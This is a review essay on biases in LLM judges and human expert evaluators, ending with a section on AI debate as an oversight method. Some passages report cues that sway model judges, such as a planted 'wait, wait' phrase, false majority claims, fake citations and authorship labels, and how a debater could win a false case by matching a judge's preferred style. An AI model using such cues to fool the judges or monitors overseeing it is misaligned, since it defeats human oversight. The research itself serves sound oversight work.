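Words that suggest reflection can also affect verdicts. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, which made DeepSeek judges more likely to choose the second. The researchers think the judges treated the first answer as a draft and the second as the result of further thought. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this cue in a benchmark of judging biases, with an example in which the second answer claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

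However, the phrase stood between two answers and wasn't part of either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge gives more or less credit to a chain that contains "wait". Either judgment could sometimes be sensible, since backtracking may correct an error but was also more common in wrong chains on easy problems in the *ReasonOps* data.

Stock openings are another possible cue. Tu and colleagues print two Qwen3-8B chains as examples, and both begin with "Okay" and a restatement of the user's request. A Qwen judge might find such an opening predictable or recognise its origin. None of the experiments in this section changes only the opening.

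### Judges that reason before the verdict

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may notice that it is responding to something irrelevant. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this by switching the reasoning mode of small Qwen3 judges on and off. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by an average of about 10.5 points across four kinds of comparison. The table shows how consistent its verdicts were when the researchers added an irrelevant cue.

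| Irrelevant cue | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Swapped order of answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Demographic group of an answer's author | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Unrelated sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Claim that Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert wrote an answer | 91.2% | 93.2% |

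Reasoning helped the judge most in resisting the influence of length and order, and least in resisting the influence of the author's name. On the hardest chat comparisons, the judge became slightly less consistent when it saw a name, falling from 85.7% to 83.7%. Some of the overall improvement may come from less guesswork rather than less bias, because any cue is less likely to sway a judge that sees a clear difference between two answers.

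Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original. On four sets of human preferences, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was on average 35 points higher when the better answer came second than when it came first, compared with 11 points for DeepSeek-R1. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer lowered accuracy by 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 33 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 28 points for the reasoning Llama and 37 for the original.

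The paper describes the reasoning models as no more robust to majority opinion, but these averages suggest they were somewhat more robust. The results for false claims of expertise are mixed. On factual questions, such claims reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy about half as much as DeepSeek-V3's, but reduced the reasoning Llama's accuracy more than the original Llama's.

Training a judge to reason can also make it less sensitive to the order of the answers. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded small Qwen models for reasoning their way to correct scores. The resulting judges gave more consistent verdicts when the answers swapped places and favoured the first answer less. But adding a reward for longer reasoning lowered the larger judge's F1 score from 75.1 to 71.3, so the benefit doesn't come from writing more.

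The gains may also be small when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers by one model to each of 650 questions. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these difficult comparisons, and deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Judges improved more when they first wrote their own criteria, which reduced contradictions by 16.1% when the order of the two answers was swapped.

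The timing of a judge's reasoning may matter too. Yin and colleagues either warned judges about a bias before the verdict or had them criticise and reconsider their verdict afterwards. Against invented citations, the warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, while self-criticism raised it only to 84.4%. Claude often recognised that a citation was fake but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased. Describing the verdict as another model's changed the results by at most 0.8 points, so favouring its own verdicts doesn't explain this.

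Letting judges reason therefore seems to reduce the influence of length and order, though not always by much. These experiments don't test whether it also reduces a preference for familiar reasoning, and its effect on self-preference was inconsistent in Roytburg and colleagues' study. Tu and colleagues' judges gave their verdicts immediately, and might have resisted misleading chains better if they could have worked through them first.

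### The missing experiment

None of these studies includes the most direct test of whether judges favour reasoning like their own. In that test, researchers would take one correct and one flawed solution to each of many problems and rewrite both in the usual styles of several models, leaving every claim, including the error, unchanged. Those models would then judge every version with no names attached.

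Suppose model A accepts 40% of the flawed solutions in its own style and 30% of those in model B's style, while model B accepts 35% of each. Model A then prefers its own style by 10 points, and model B prefers neither style. Subtracting model B's preference from model A's gives a difference of 10 points and cancels out general leniency and shared tastes, as in the preference leakage score.

Acceptance rates for correct solutions would help show whether a familiar style makes a judge more lenient or better at checking. A more lenient judge would accept more correct and more flawed solutions, while one that checks better would accept more correct solutions but fewer flawed ones. Better checking would be a good reason to choose an overseer that reasons like the solver.

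The closest studies each lack part of this design. *Preference Leakage* had judges score models trained on their own and each other's answers, but the models' answers differed in content as well as style. Mahbub and Feng tested judges on rewritten programs, but they used only two judges, both from the Llama family, and didn't include flawed programs written to match each judge's style. Shihab and colleagues didn't compare styles typical of different models. These studies show that judges respond to style, but they don't show that a judge will accept a flawed chain because it reads like one of its own.

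## How human experts judge reasoning unlike their own

If human experts trust reasoning more when it resembles their own, as many people assume, then replacing a model judge with a person would only change whose reasoning is favored. Psychologists and economists have studied versions of this assumption for decades, but their results depend heavily on which kind of similarity they examined.

Suppose several teachers mark the solution to the counting problem that gives 53. A teacher who always adds totals shares the solution's style and may find it easy to follow. One who has already got 53 too shares its conclusion and has little reason to look for a mistake. One who specialises in counting problems shares its subject and has probably often seen pupils count the multiples of 15 twice. Each is "similar" to the author, but that alone is not a good reason to predict the same leniency from all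 of them.

### Two arguments for one conclusion

The best-known evidence on reasoning style comes from Peng and Nisbett's *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999). They argue that Chinese tradition encourages dialectical thinking, which means finding some truth on both sides of an apparent contradiction, while Western tradition encourages deciding which side is right. In one of their five studies, people chose between two arguments for the same conclusion, so agreement with the conclusion could not explain their choice.

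The participants were 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students at the University of Michigan, all in the natural sciences but none of them physicists. They read two arguments against Aristotle's view that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The logical argument, a version of Galileo's, was that if a heavy object sits on top of a light one, the pair weighs more than the heavy object alone and should fall faster, but the slower light object should also hold the heavy one back. Since the pair can't fall both faster and slower, Aristotle must be wrong. The dialectical argument was that Aristotle's assumption must be wrong because he considered objects in isolation from wind, weather and height.

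The students also read two arguments for the existence of God. The logical argument was that everything has a cause and the chain of causes must begin somewhere. The dialectical argument was that when two people look at a cup from opposite sides, only one sees the handle, so there must be a God above individual perspectives who sees the whole.

For each pair, the students said which argument was more persuasive and which they liked more. Peng and Nisbett scored each student from 0 to 4 by counting their dialectical choices. The Chinese students averaged 2.22 and the Americans 1.56, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium.

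A score of 2 means no overall preference. With 32 people and this much variation, the Chinese students' average of 2.22 is not reliably different from 2. Peng and Nisbett describe each group as preferring its own tradition's arguments. The data firmly support this for the Americans, who clearly favoured the logical arguments, but not for the Chinese students, who were close to evenly divided.

The arguments also differed in quality. Galileo derives a contradiction from Aristotle's view, while the dialectical argument is only that Aristotle left something out. An unbiased judge should prefer Galileo's argument. The logical argument for God is flawed because it starts from the claim that everything has a cause and concludes that something exists without one. With only two topics, it is hard to tell whether the students were responding to a style of reasoning or to these particular arguments.

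The study also did not measure how each student reasoned. It used nationality as a substitute, which may be a poor one. *Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that used ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking and found little evidence that consistent differences between individuals explain the differences between cultures. A Chinese student who prefers the cup argument may not reason that way about other topics.

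### Replications of the cultural difference

Peng and Nisbett's other studies found larger differences, though in tasks less like judging an argument. When the same students wrote about a conflict between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese students and 26% of the Americans saw fault on both sides and looked for a compromise. In another study, 102 undergraduates in Michigan and 136 in Beijing rated short summaries of research. Some read only one of two conflicting findings, and others read both. Reading both strengthened the Americans' belief in the more plausible finding, while the Chinese students gave the two findings more similar ratings. Peng and Nisbett regard both reactions as mistakes, because evidence against a plausible claim shouldn't strengthen belief in it, and evidence for a stronger claim shouldn't make a weak one more believable.

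Later researchers have had trouble reproducing some of these results. Peng and Nisbett had found that Chinese students liked paradoxical Yiddish proverbs more than Americans did. When another team gave the same proverbs to 34 American and 19 Asian students, both groups preferred the paradoxical ones, by similar amounts. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) retested two of the original experiments and added a new one. The Chinese and French participants behaved similarly in all three.

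*Are There Cross-Cultural Differences in Reasoning?* (Lee and Johnson-Laird, 2006) tested whether East Asians are worse at noticing contradictions, as they should be if they tolerate them more. Twenty students in Hong Kong and twenty at Princeton read sets of statements about a person or object and tried to write a consistent description. Some sets looked consistent but were impossible to satisfy. The Hong Kong students fell for this illusion on 30% of the problems in Chinese and 28% of those in English, and the Princeton students on 29%. These rates are nearly identical, though the groups were small.

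Their other experiment suggests that a person's way of reasoning is easy to change. In one example, students read that a pilot who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, and that this pilot did not die. They then had to explain why. They could deduce that the pilot had not fallen without a parachute, or use general knowledge to suggest that the plane was on the ground. Among the Hong Kong students, 9 of the 10 who had just spent half an hour on logic problems mostly gave deductions, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not. The Princeton students shifted in the same direction. A judge's own style of reasoning may therefore depend on what the judge has just been doing.

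Some cultural differences in thinking are still probably real. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, reports that many studies have replicated the finding that people differ in how much they see the world as contradictory and changing. Carstensen and colleagues report that an earlier project with adults tested 12 supposed differences between cultures and found robust differences in the predicted direction for 5. But believing that the world is full of contradictions isn't the same as accepting a weaker argument because it has a familiar form. One experiment with 66 people and two topics is weak evidence on that narrower question.

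When people have a stake in a disagreement, their own position seems to influence their judgment more than their culture does. Van der Henst's *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context* describes a comparison of Japanese and French participants whose views another person challenged. Both groups gave more weight to their own view than to the challenger's. This is a preference for a shared belief, and would arise whatever style of argument the challenger used.

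### One's own argument under another name

An argument that a person has just written resembles their own reasoning as closely as any argument can. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge such arguments without knowing they had written them.

The researchers recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave them five short logic problems. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one of the five problems, the researchers told each participant that they had originally given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's.

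Of these participants, 47% did not report noticing the swap when the researchers later described it. Within this group, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer that the researchers had attributed to them. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. The table shows that they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

| Participant's own argument, shown as another's | Rejected, experiment 1 | Rejected, experiment 2 |
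|---|---|---|
| For a valid answer | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| For an invalid answer | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |

Participants had been much less discerning when they wrote the arguments. In the second experiment, they first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote reasons for it and could change their answer. Those who later missed the swap changed 24% of their valid answers to that problem and 20% of their invalid ones, so writing out their reasons evidently did not help them see which answers were wrong.

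These results are hard to reconcile with a strong, automatic trust in familiar reasoning, because most participants rejected arguments they had written in their own words minutes earlier. But the researchers could have missed a weaker preference. To detect one, they would have to compare how often people reject their own arguments with how often they reject equally good arguments written by strangers. For example, if people rejected 56% of their own arguments and 66% of strangers' arguments, familiarity would have lowered the rejection rate by ten percentage points.

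The swap also led participants to believe they had given a different answer, so the argument contradicted what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues think this matters because people examine an argument most thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion. To separate the effect of disagreement from that of authorship, researchers could present a participant's argument as a stranger's but correctly remind the participant of the original answer. If people then accepted the argument without much thought, disagreement would be the main cause of the extra scrutiny, and authorship would matter little.

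The rise in valid answers among people who missed the swap, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, is weaker evidence of scrutiny than it seems. The researchers had told everyone who gave an invalid answer that they had given the valid one, so a participant who ignored the argument and always kept the attributed answer would have given a valid answer 59% of the time. The difference in rejection rates between good and bad arguments is better evidence, though it could also come from people solving the problem again from scratch instead of evaluating the argument.

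Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt. The analysis excluded everyone who said they noticed the swap, and they tended to be the better reasoners, so the remaining participants may not have paid much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly reported noticing, compared with 41% of the others. But inattention alone would not make people reject invalid arguments more often than valid ones. The exclusion rule was also very broad, since only 32% of those who said they had noticed could identify the right problem. Even so, the results describe the less able half of the sample better than they describe experts.

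Language models, like people, can find more mistakes in their own work when it appears to be someone else's. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at telling its good patches from its bad ones when they seemed to come from a user.

People who know an argument is someone else's don't necessarily judge it by that person's reputation. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that respect for a speaker affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but that people who make the same effort will rate it the same way whoever it came from. In an experiment they describe, people received equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their ratings. This appears to conflict with the finding that people rated fallacious news comments as more logical when the comments were labeled as written by a person. Effort might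 explain the difference, since people may read a news comment quickly and rely on the label.

### Believable conclusions

People also judge an argument more leniently when they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked people whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises, and varied whether the conclusion was believable. One of their arguments runs as follows:

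- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The premises show only that some cigarettes, the inexpensive ones, are not addictive. Every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette. The mistake is easier to see in an argument of the same form with an absurd conclusion: no millionaires are hard workers, some rich people are hard workers, therefore some millionaires are not rich.

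The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument, averaged over three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion and 10% when they did not (bottom row). They were also worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, with acceptance rates differing by 18 points instead of 46. Style can't explain these differences, because arguments of the same form appeared with both kinds of conclusion.

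Psychologists disagree about how believing a conclusion affects people's judgment of the argument for it. Trouche and colleagues take the usual view that people check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, used people's confidence ratings to argue that belief mainly makes them more willing to say "valid", without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If overseers are too willing to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe, a stricter threshold for acceptance could correct this, but it would not make up for checks they never made.

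The link between belief bias and culture is disputed. In 2002, a team that included Nisbett reported that Koreans made more errors than American students when judging the validity of arguments about concrete subjects, although the two groups were equally accurate on abstract ones. The team concluded that Koreans find it harder to set aside what an argument is about. Unsworth and Medin, in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, reanalysed the data and, according to Lee and Johnson-Laird, found no reliable difference between the cultures.

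### Scientists and studies they agree with

Scientific training does not stop people's beliefs from influencing how they judge research. Koehler (1993), in *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality*, tested 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, and 195 practising scientists who were on opposite sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception. Both the students and the practising scientists gave higher ratings to research whose results agreed with their prior beliefs.

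The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of a study's methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Narrow questions seem to leave less room for prior belief, which is encouraging for anyone designing a marking scheme. Similarly, LongCat-Flash-Chat's preference for its own answers fell sharply when it had to compare answers on five separate criteria. But reviewers showed the effect even on specific questions, and they must still combine their narrow judgments into a verdict.

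The same thing happens when the belief is only a prediction. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose predictions were confirmed rated the study's methods more highly and found the results more important, more interesting and more obvious.

These ratings could arise because people like evidence that supports their views or because they examine opposing evidence more closely. Edwards (1996) discusses the second possibility, starting from an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found their own side's arguments more convincing. The experimenters suggested that people take arguments compatible with their views at face value and scrutinise incompatible ones. According to Peng and Nisbett, participants who read about two studies with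 opposite findings and different methods ended up more convinced of their original view than people who had read about neither.

Scrutinizing work one disagrees with can uncover real flaws, but it can mislead when work one agrees with gets less scrutiny. Suppose a reviewer reads ten studies on each side of a question, and every study has one serious flaw. If the reviewer finds 80% of the flaws in the studies they disagree with and 30% of those in the studies they agree with, eight studies on one side will look flawed and only three on the other. A colleague who checked the criticisms one by one would find them all correct, even though together they wrongly suggest that one side's studies are weaker.

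Favouring results that fit one's beliefs can be reasonable, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, and Koehler considers this defence of the scientists in his study. The defence is weaker for an overseer whose task is to check the reasoning, because a surprising result can be a good reason to suspect an error somewhere, but not to mark down a correct step.

### Teachers and examiners

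Sternberg and Grigorenko's research on thinking styles in schools in the 1990s is the field study closest to the common claim. They used questionnaires to find out how teachers and pupils preferred to think, for example whether they liked to follow instructions, devise their own approach or evaluate other people's. Pupils whose styles were closer to their teacher's received higher grades and more favourable evaluations. Teachers also tended to overestimate how closely their pupils' styles matched their own.

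This is evidence about style, but it doesn't clearly show biased marking. A pupil who thinks like the teacher may understand the teacher's explanations better and do better work. The teacher may also set tasks that suit both of them. The teachers knew the pupils, so their evaluations could reflect behaviour in class as well as the quality of the written work. To isolate the marking, researchers could have each teacher grade anonymous work by another teacher's pupils. The questionnaires are a further problem, because Cuneo and colleagues found that measures of this kind are hard to separate from personality tests.

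Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012), in *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, used a much stronger design. They analysed all the entry exams to the Spanish judiciary between 2003 and 2007, in which applicants were randomly assigned to committees, so neither their preferences nor their ability affected who examined them. Applicants who excelled in the same areas as their examiners were significantly more likely to be hired.

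This is probably because examiners are stricter about the subjects they know best, not because they favour people like themselves. In the 2009 version of their paper, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga report that committee members tended to be more demanding at the stages where they knew more. An invented example shows how this strictness can lead examiners to hire people like themselves. Suppose that applicants must pass in both civil and criminal law, and that a committee of civil lawyers requires 7 out of 10 in civil law but only 5 in criminal law. Ana scores 8 in civil law and 5 in criminal law, so she passes. Luis scores 5 in civil law and 8 in criminal law, so he fails. If criminal lawyers made up the committee and the requirements were reversed, Luis would pass and Ana would fail.

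In this example, each committee gives an advantage to applicants who share its strengths because it asks so little in the subject it knows less well, not because it is generous to its own subject. A common pass mark for both subjects, or a committee with expertise in both, might therefore help Luis, but telling the civil lawyers to be less partial to civil law, as one would to remedy favouritism, would not.

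The Spanish results also suggest another possible cause of the "affinity bias" that Goel and colleagues found in model judges. A model that is good at algebra and bad at geometry might reject weak algebra but accept weak geometry. It would then favour solvers with the same strengths, even if it neither detected nor preferred work similar to its own.

### Reviewers who know the field

An experiment at a leading American medical school found that grant reviewers, like the Spanish examiners, were stricter in the subjects they knew best. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 reviewers to 150 research proposals, which gave them 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, and they gave lower scores to those closer to their own areas of expertise.

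Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply favoured work like their own. Specialists may notice problems that others miss. A reviewer who has used a technique for years knows how often it fails, whereas an outsider may take the description on trust. Specialists may also not want a competitor to get the money, or they may prefer work that seems fresh. The last explanation fits poorly with another result of the experiment, since reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Lower scores alone don't show that the specialists judged more accurately.

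Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, also tried to measure accuracy. She studied nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work. She estimated an application's quality from the applicant's later publications on the same topic, whether or not the application was funded.

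An applicant whose work many reviewers have cited is probably a good scientist, which makes bias hard to isolate. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Applicants with a larger number of permanent members in their own area had a better chance of funding than their quality warranted. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in their members' own areas. Li found that the benefit of this better information slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so excluding close reviewers could lower the quality of funded research.

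Closeness lowered scores in Boudreau and colleagues' study but raised the chance of funding in Li's, and differences between the two settings could explain this. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers scored anonymous proposals, while Li's knew the applicants' names and discussed applications in a committee, where a member can argue for a favourite. Li also counted reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work, so these reviewers had already found it useful. A specialist who has never cited the applicant might be much less favourable.

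A knowledgeable reviewer can be worth having despite being partial. Suppose a specialist accepts 90% of good proposals and 40% of poor ones, while an outsider accepts 60% of good proposals and 30% of poor ones. The specialist is more lenient and accepts more of the poor proposals, but is also better at telling good from poor.

| 100 proposals | Good ones accepted | Poor ones accepted | Correct verdicts | Accepted proposals that are good |
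|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, specialist | 45 | 20 | 75 | 69% |
| 50 good, outsider | 30 | 15 | 65 | 67% |
| 10 good, specialist | 9 | 36 | 63 | 20% |
| 10 good, outsider | 6 | 27 | 69 | 18% |

The specialist gives more correct verdicts when half the proposals are good, but the outsider does when only a tenth are, because a lenient reviewer then has many more poor proposals to let through. The proposals the specialist accepts are slightly better in both cases. The choice of reviewer therefore depends on how common good work is and how much harm a wrong acceptance does.

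The effect of a reviewer's bias towards a field also depends on what the reviewer compares. A specialist who adds one point to every proposal in a favourite field will still rank the proposals within that field correctly. The extra point matters only when those proposals compete with proposals from other fields or must meet a fixed standard. An organisation could therefore let specialists rank work in their own field and have somebody else decide how much of it to accept.

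### A proof that divides mathematicians

In the studies above, checking the logic or waiting for the results could in principle settle who was right. Experts may also disagree about what a sound argument requires. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof.

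The argument concerns the fact that the integral of $1/x$ is the natural logarithm. The usual formula for integrating a power fails in this case, because it would mean dividing by zero. In outline, the argument starts from the other powers, for which

$$\int_1^x t^k\,dt = \frac{x^{k+1}-1}{k+1} \qquad (k \neq -1),$$

and lets $k$ approach $-1$. The right-hand side then approaches $\ln x$, and the argument concludes that this is the integral of $1/t$. The conclusion is correct. But the argument takes for granted that the integral of $t^k$ approaches the integral of $1/t$ as $k$ approaches $-1$. That is true here, but a similar step can fail for other functions, so a strict reader will want a reason.

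The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether the argument was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers then showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

The mathematicians who accepted the argument seem to have regarded the gap as a step that a proof may leave out. If they had merely overlooked it, the objection should have changed more of their verdicts. Differences in belief or knowledge don't explain the disagreement well either, because every participant would have known that the conclusion is true, and the calculus is elementary for a research mathematician. This is the closest the human evidence comes to showing a difference in expert reasoning style, although the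 study did not test whether pure mathematicians prefer arguments by other pure mathematicians. It also used only one argument, chosen because its validity was open to question, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur.

Overseers of AI systems can't resolve this kind of disagreement as they might an error, with more time, more expertise or a second reading, because both sides have already seen the gap. If the people who mark steps to train a process reward model have different standards for what a solution may leave out, the model will learn a mixture of those standards, and a solver could lose marks for writing like an applied mathematician. The marking instructions need to specify how much a step must justify.

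## Debates and explanations written for a judge

If examiners give lower marks to solutions written like an applied mathematician's, a model trained on those marks will start to write like a pure mathematician. This training can lead the model to reason soundly or only to appear to.

Debate is an oversight method that tries to use this pressure. In the version Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Only one debater can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In the counting problem, one debater would argue for 53 and the other for 47. The second could point out that 15 is on both lists, which the judge can check quickly without learning how to solve the problem.

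Debate assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, but this can fail when the judge favors a certain style of argument. If a judge tends to vote for the debater who uses more technical vocabulary, the debater defending the false claim can win by using more of it, and training will reinforce the habit. A preference for reasoning like the judge's own would be a similar weakness.

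### When a debate helps the judge

In early experiments, debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, and had weaker models judge stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody replies. On the reading tasks, debate was not significantly better than having the judge answer without the text.

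*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer. A proposer wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge then marked the solution right or wrong. The table shows how much better the judges scored with a critic than with the proposer alone. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

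| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the critic reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Elasky and colleagues found that these critics were better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judges checked what the critics said. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

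Every judge in this experiment came from the same developer as its debaters. Other studies found that verifiers are especially lenient towards models from their own family, but a critic from the same family could evidently still make the judges here stricter. The experiment doesn't show whether a critic or judge from another developer would have done better.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have firm views on a subject. They screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

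The judges read factual claims about COVID-19, such as that pregnant women are at increased risk of severe illness. They marked each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds. They cited sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict. The judge then answered again. The table shows accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

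| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The sceptics moved towards the truth after a debate by as much as the mainstream judges. But they also improved with a single adviser, and the 4.7-point difference between their final scores in the two conditions was not significant. Most of debate's overall advantage came from mainstream judges, who became less accurate after listening to one adviser.

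The single adviser was persuasive even when wrong. When it argued against a judge's answer, 74.7% of judges who had been wrong corrected themselves, but 50.7% of those who had been right abandoned their answer. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

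However, the sceptics started only about two points behind the mainstream judges in the debates. A person can believe that the virus came from a laboratory and still know who is at risk from it. The judges' general beliefs had little effect on their answers to these claims, so the experiment is a weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief. The sessions in which judges were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer are more informative. Judges corrected themselves in 33.3% of these after a debate and 41.9% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

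The comparison between debate and consultancy is also biased towards debate. After the consultancy sessions, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 people to judge debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher than in the consultancy sessions, but people who reason carefully may gain more from hearing two sides.

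The researchers then gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges and asked it to judge in their place. Its accuracy after debates rose from 69.8% without a persona to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, even though half the personas had sceptical beliefs. But GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on debates no more often with a persona (66.1%) than without one (67.9%), so its higher accuracy is not evidence about how people with those beliefs respond to debate.

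*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions on which a false general belief should lead to a false specific answer. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research into them rather than restricting an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 such questions, and each human participant judged only one.

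Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, which makes its gain look larger. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the other group's and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Still, this is better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, because most of the judges began with the wrong answer.

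Models gained less from the same debates. The table shows the accuracy of six model judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. These judges had far more knowledge of the topics than the human participants, so most had less to gain from the debates. Gemma's accuracy after the debate was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so small models may be less accurate after reading two confident arguments than when given only the question.

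When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief, debate sometimes strengthened it. With debate, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and GPT-5.2 may simply have followed their instructions more closely. Telling a model to believe something is close to telling it what to answer, whereas a person with a mistaken belief can still want to be right.

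### Judges and debaters from the same family

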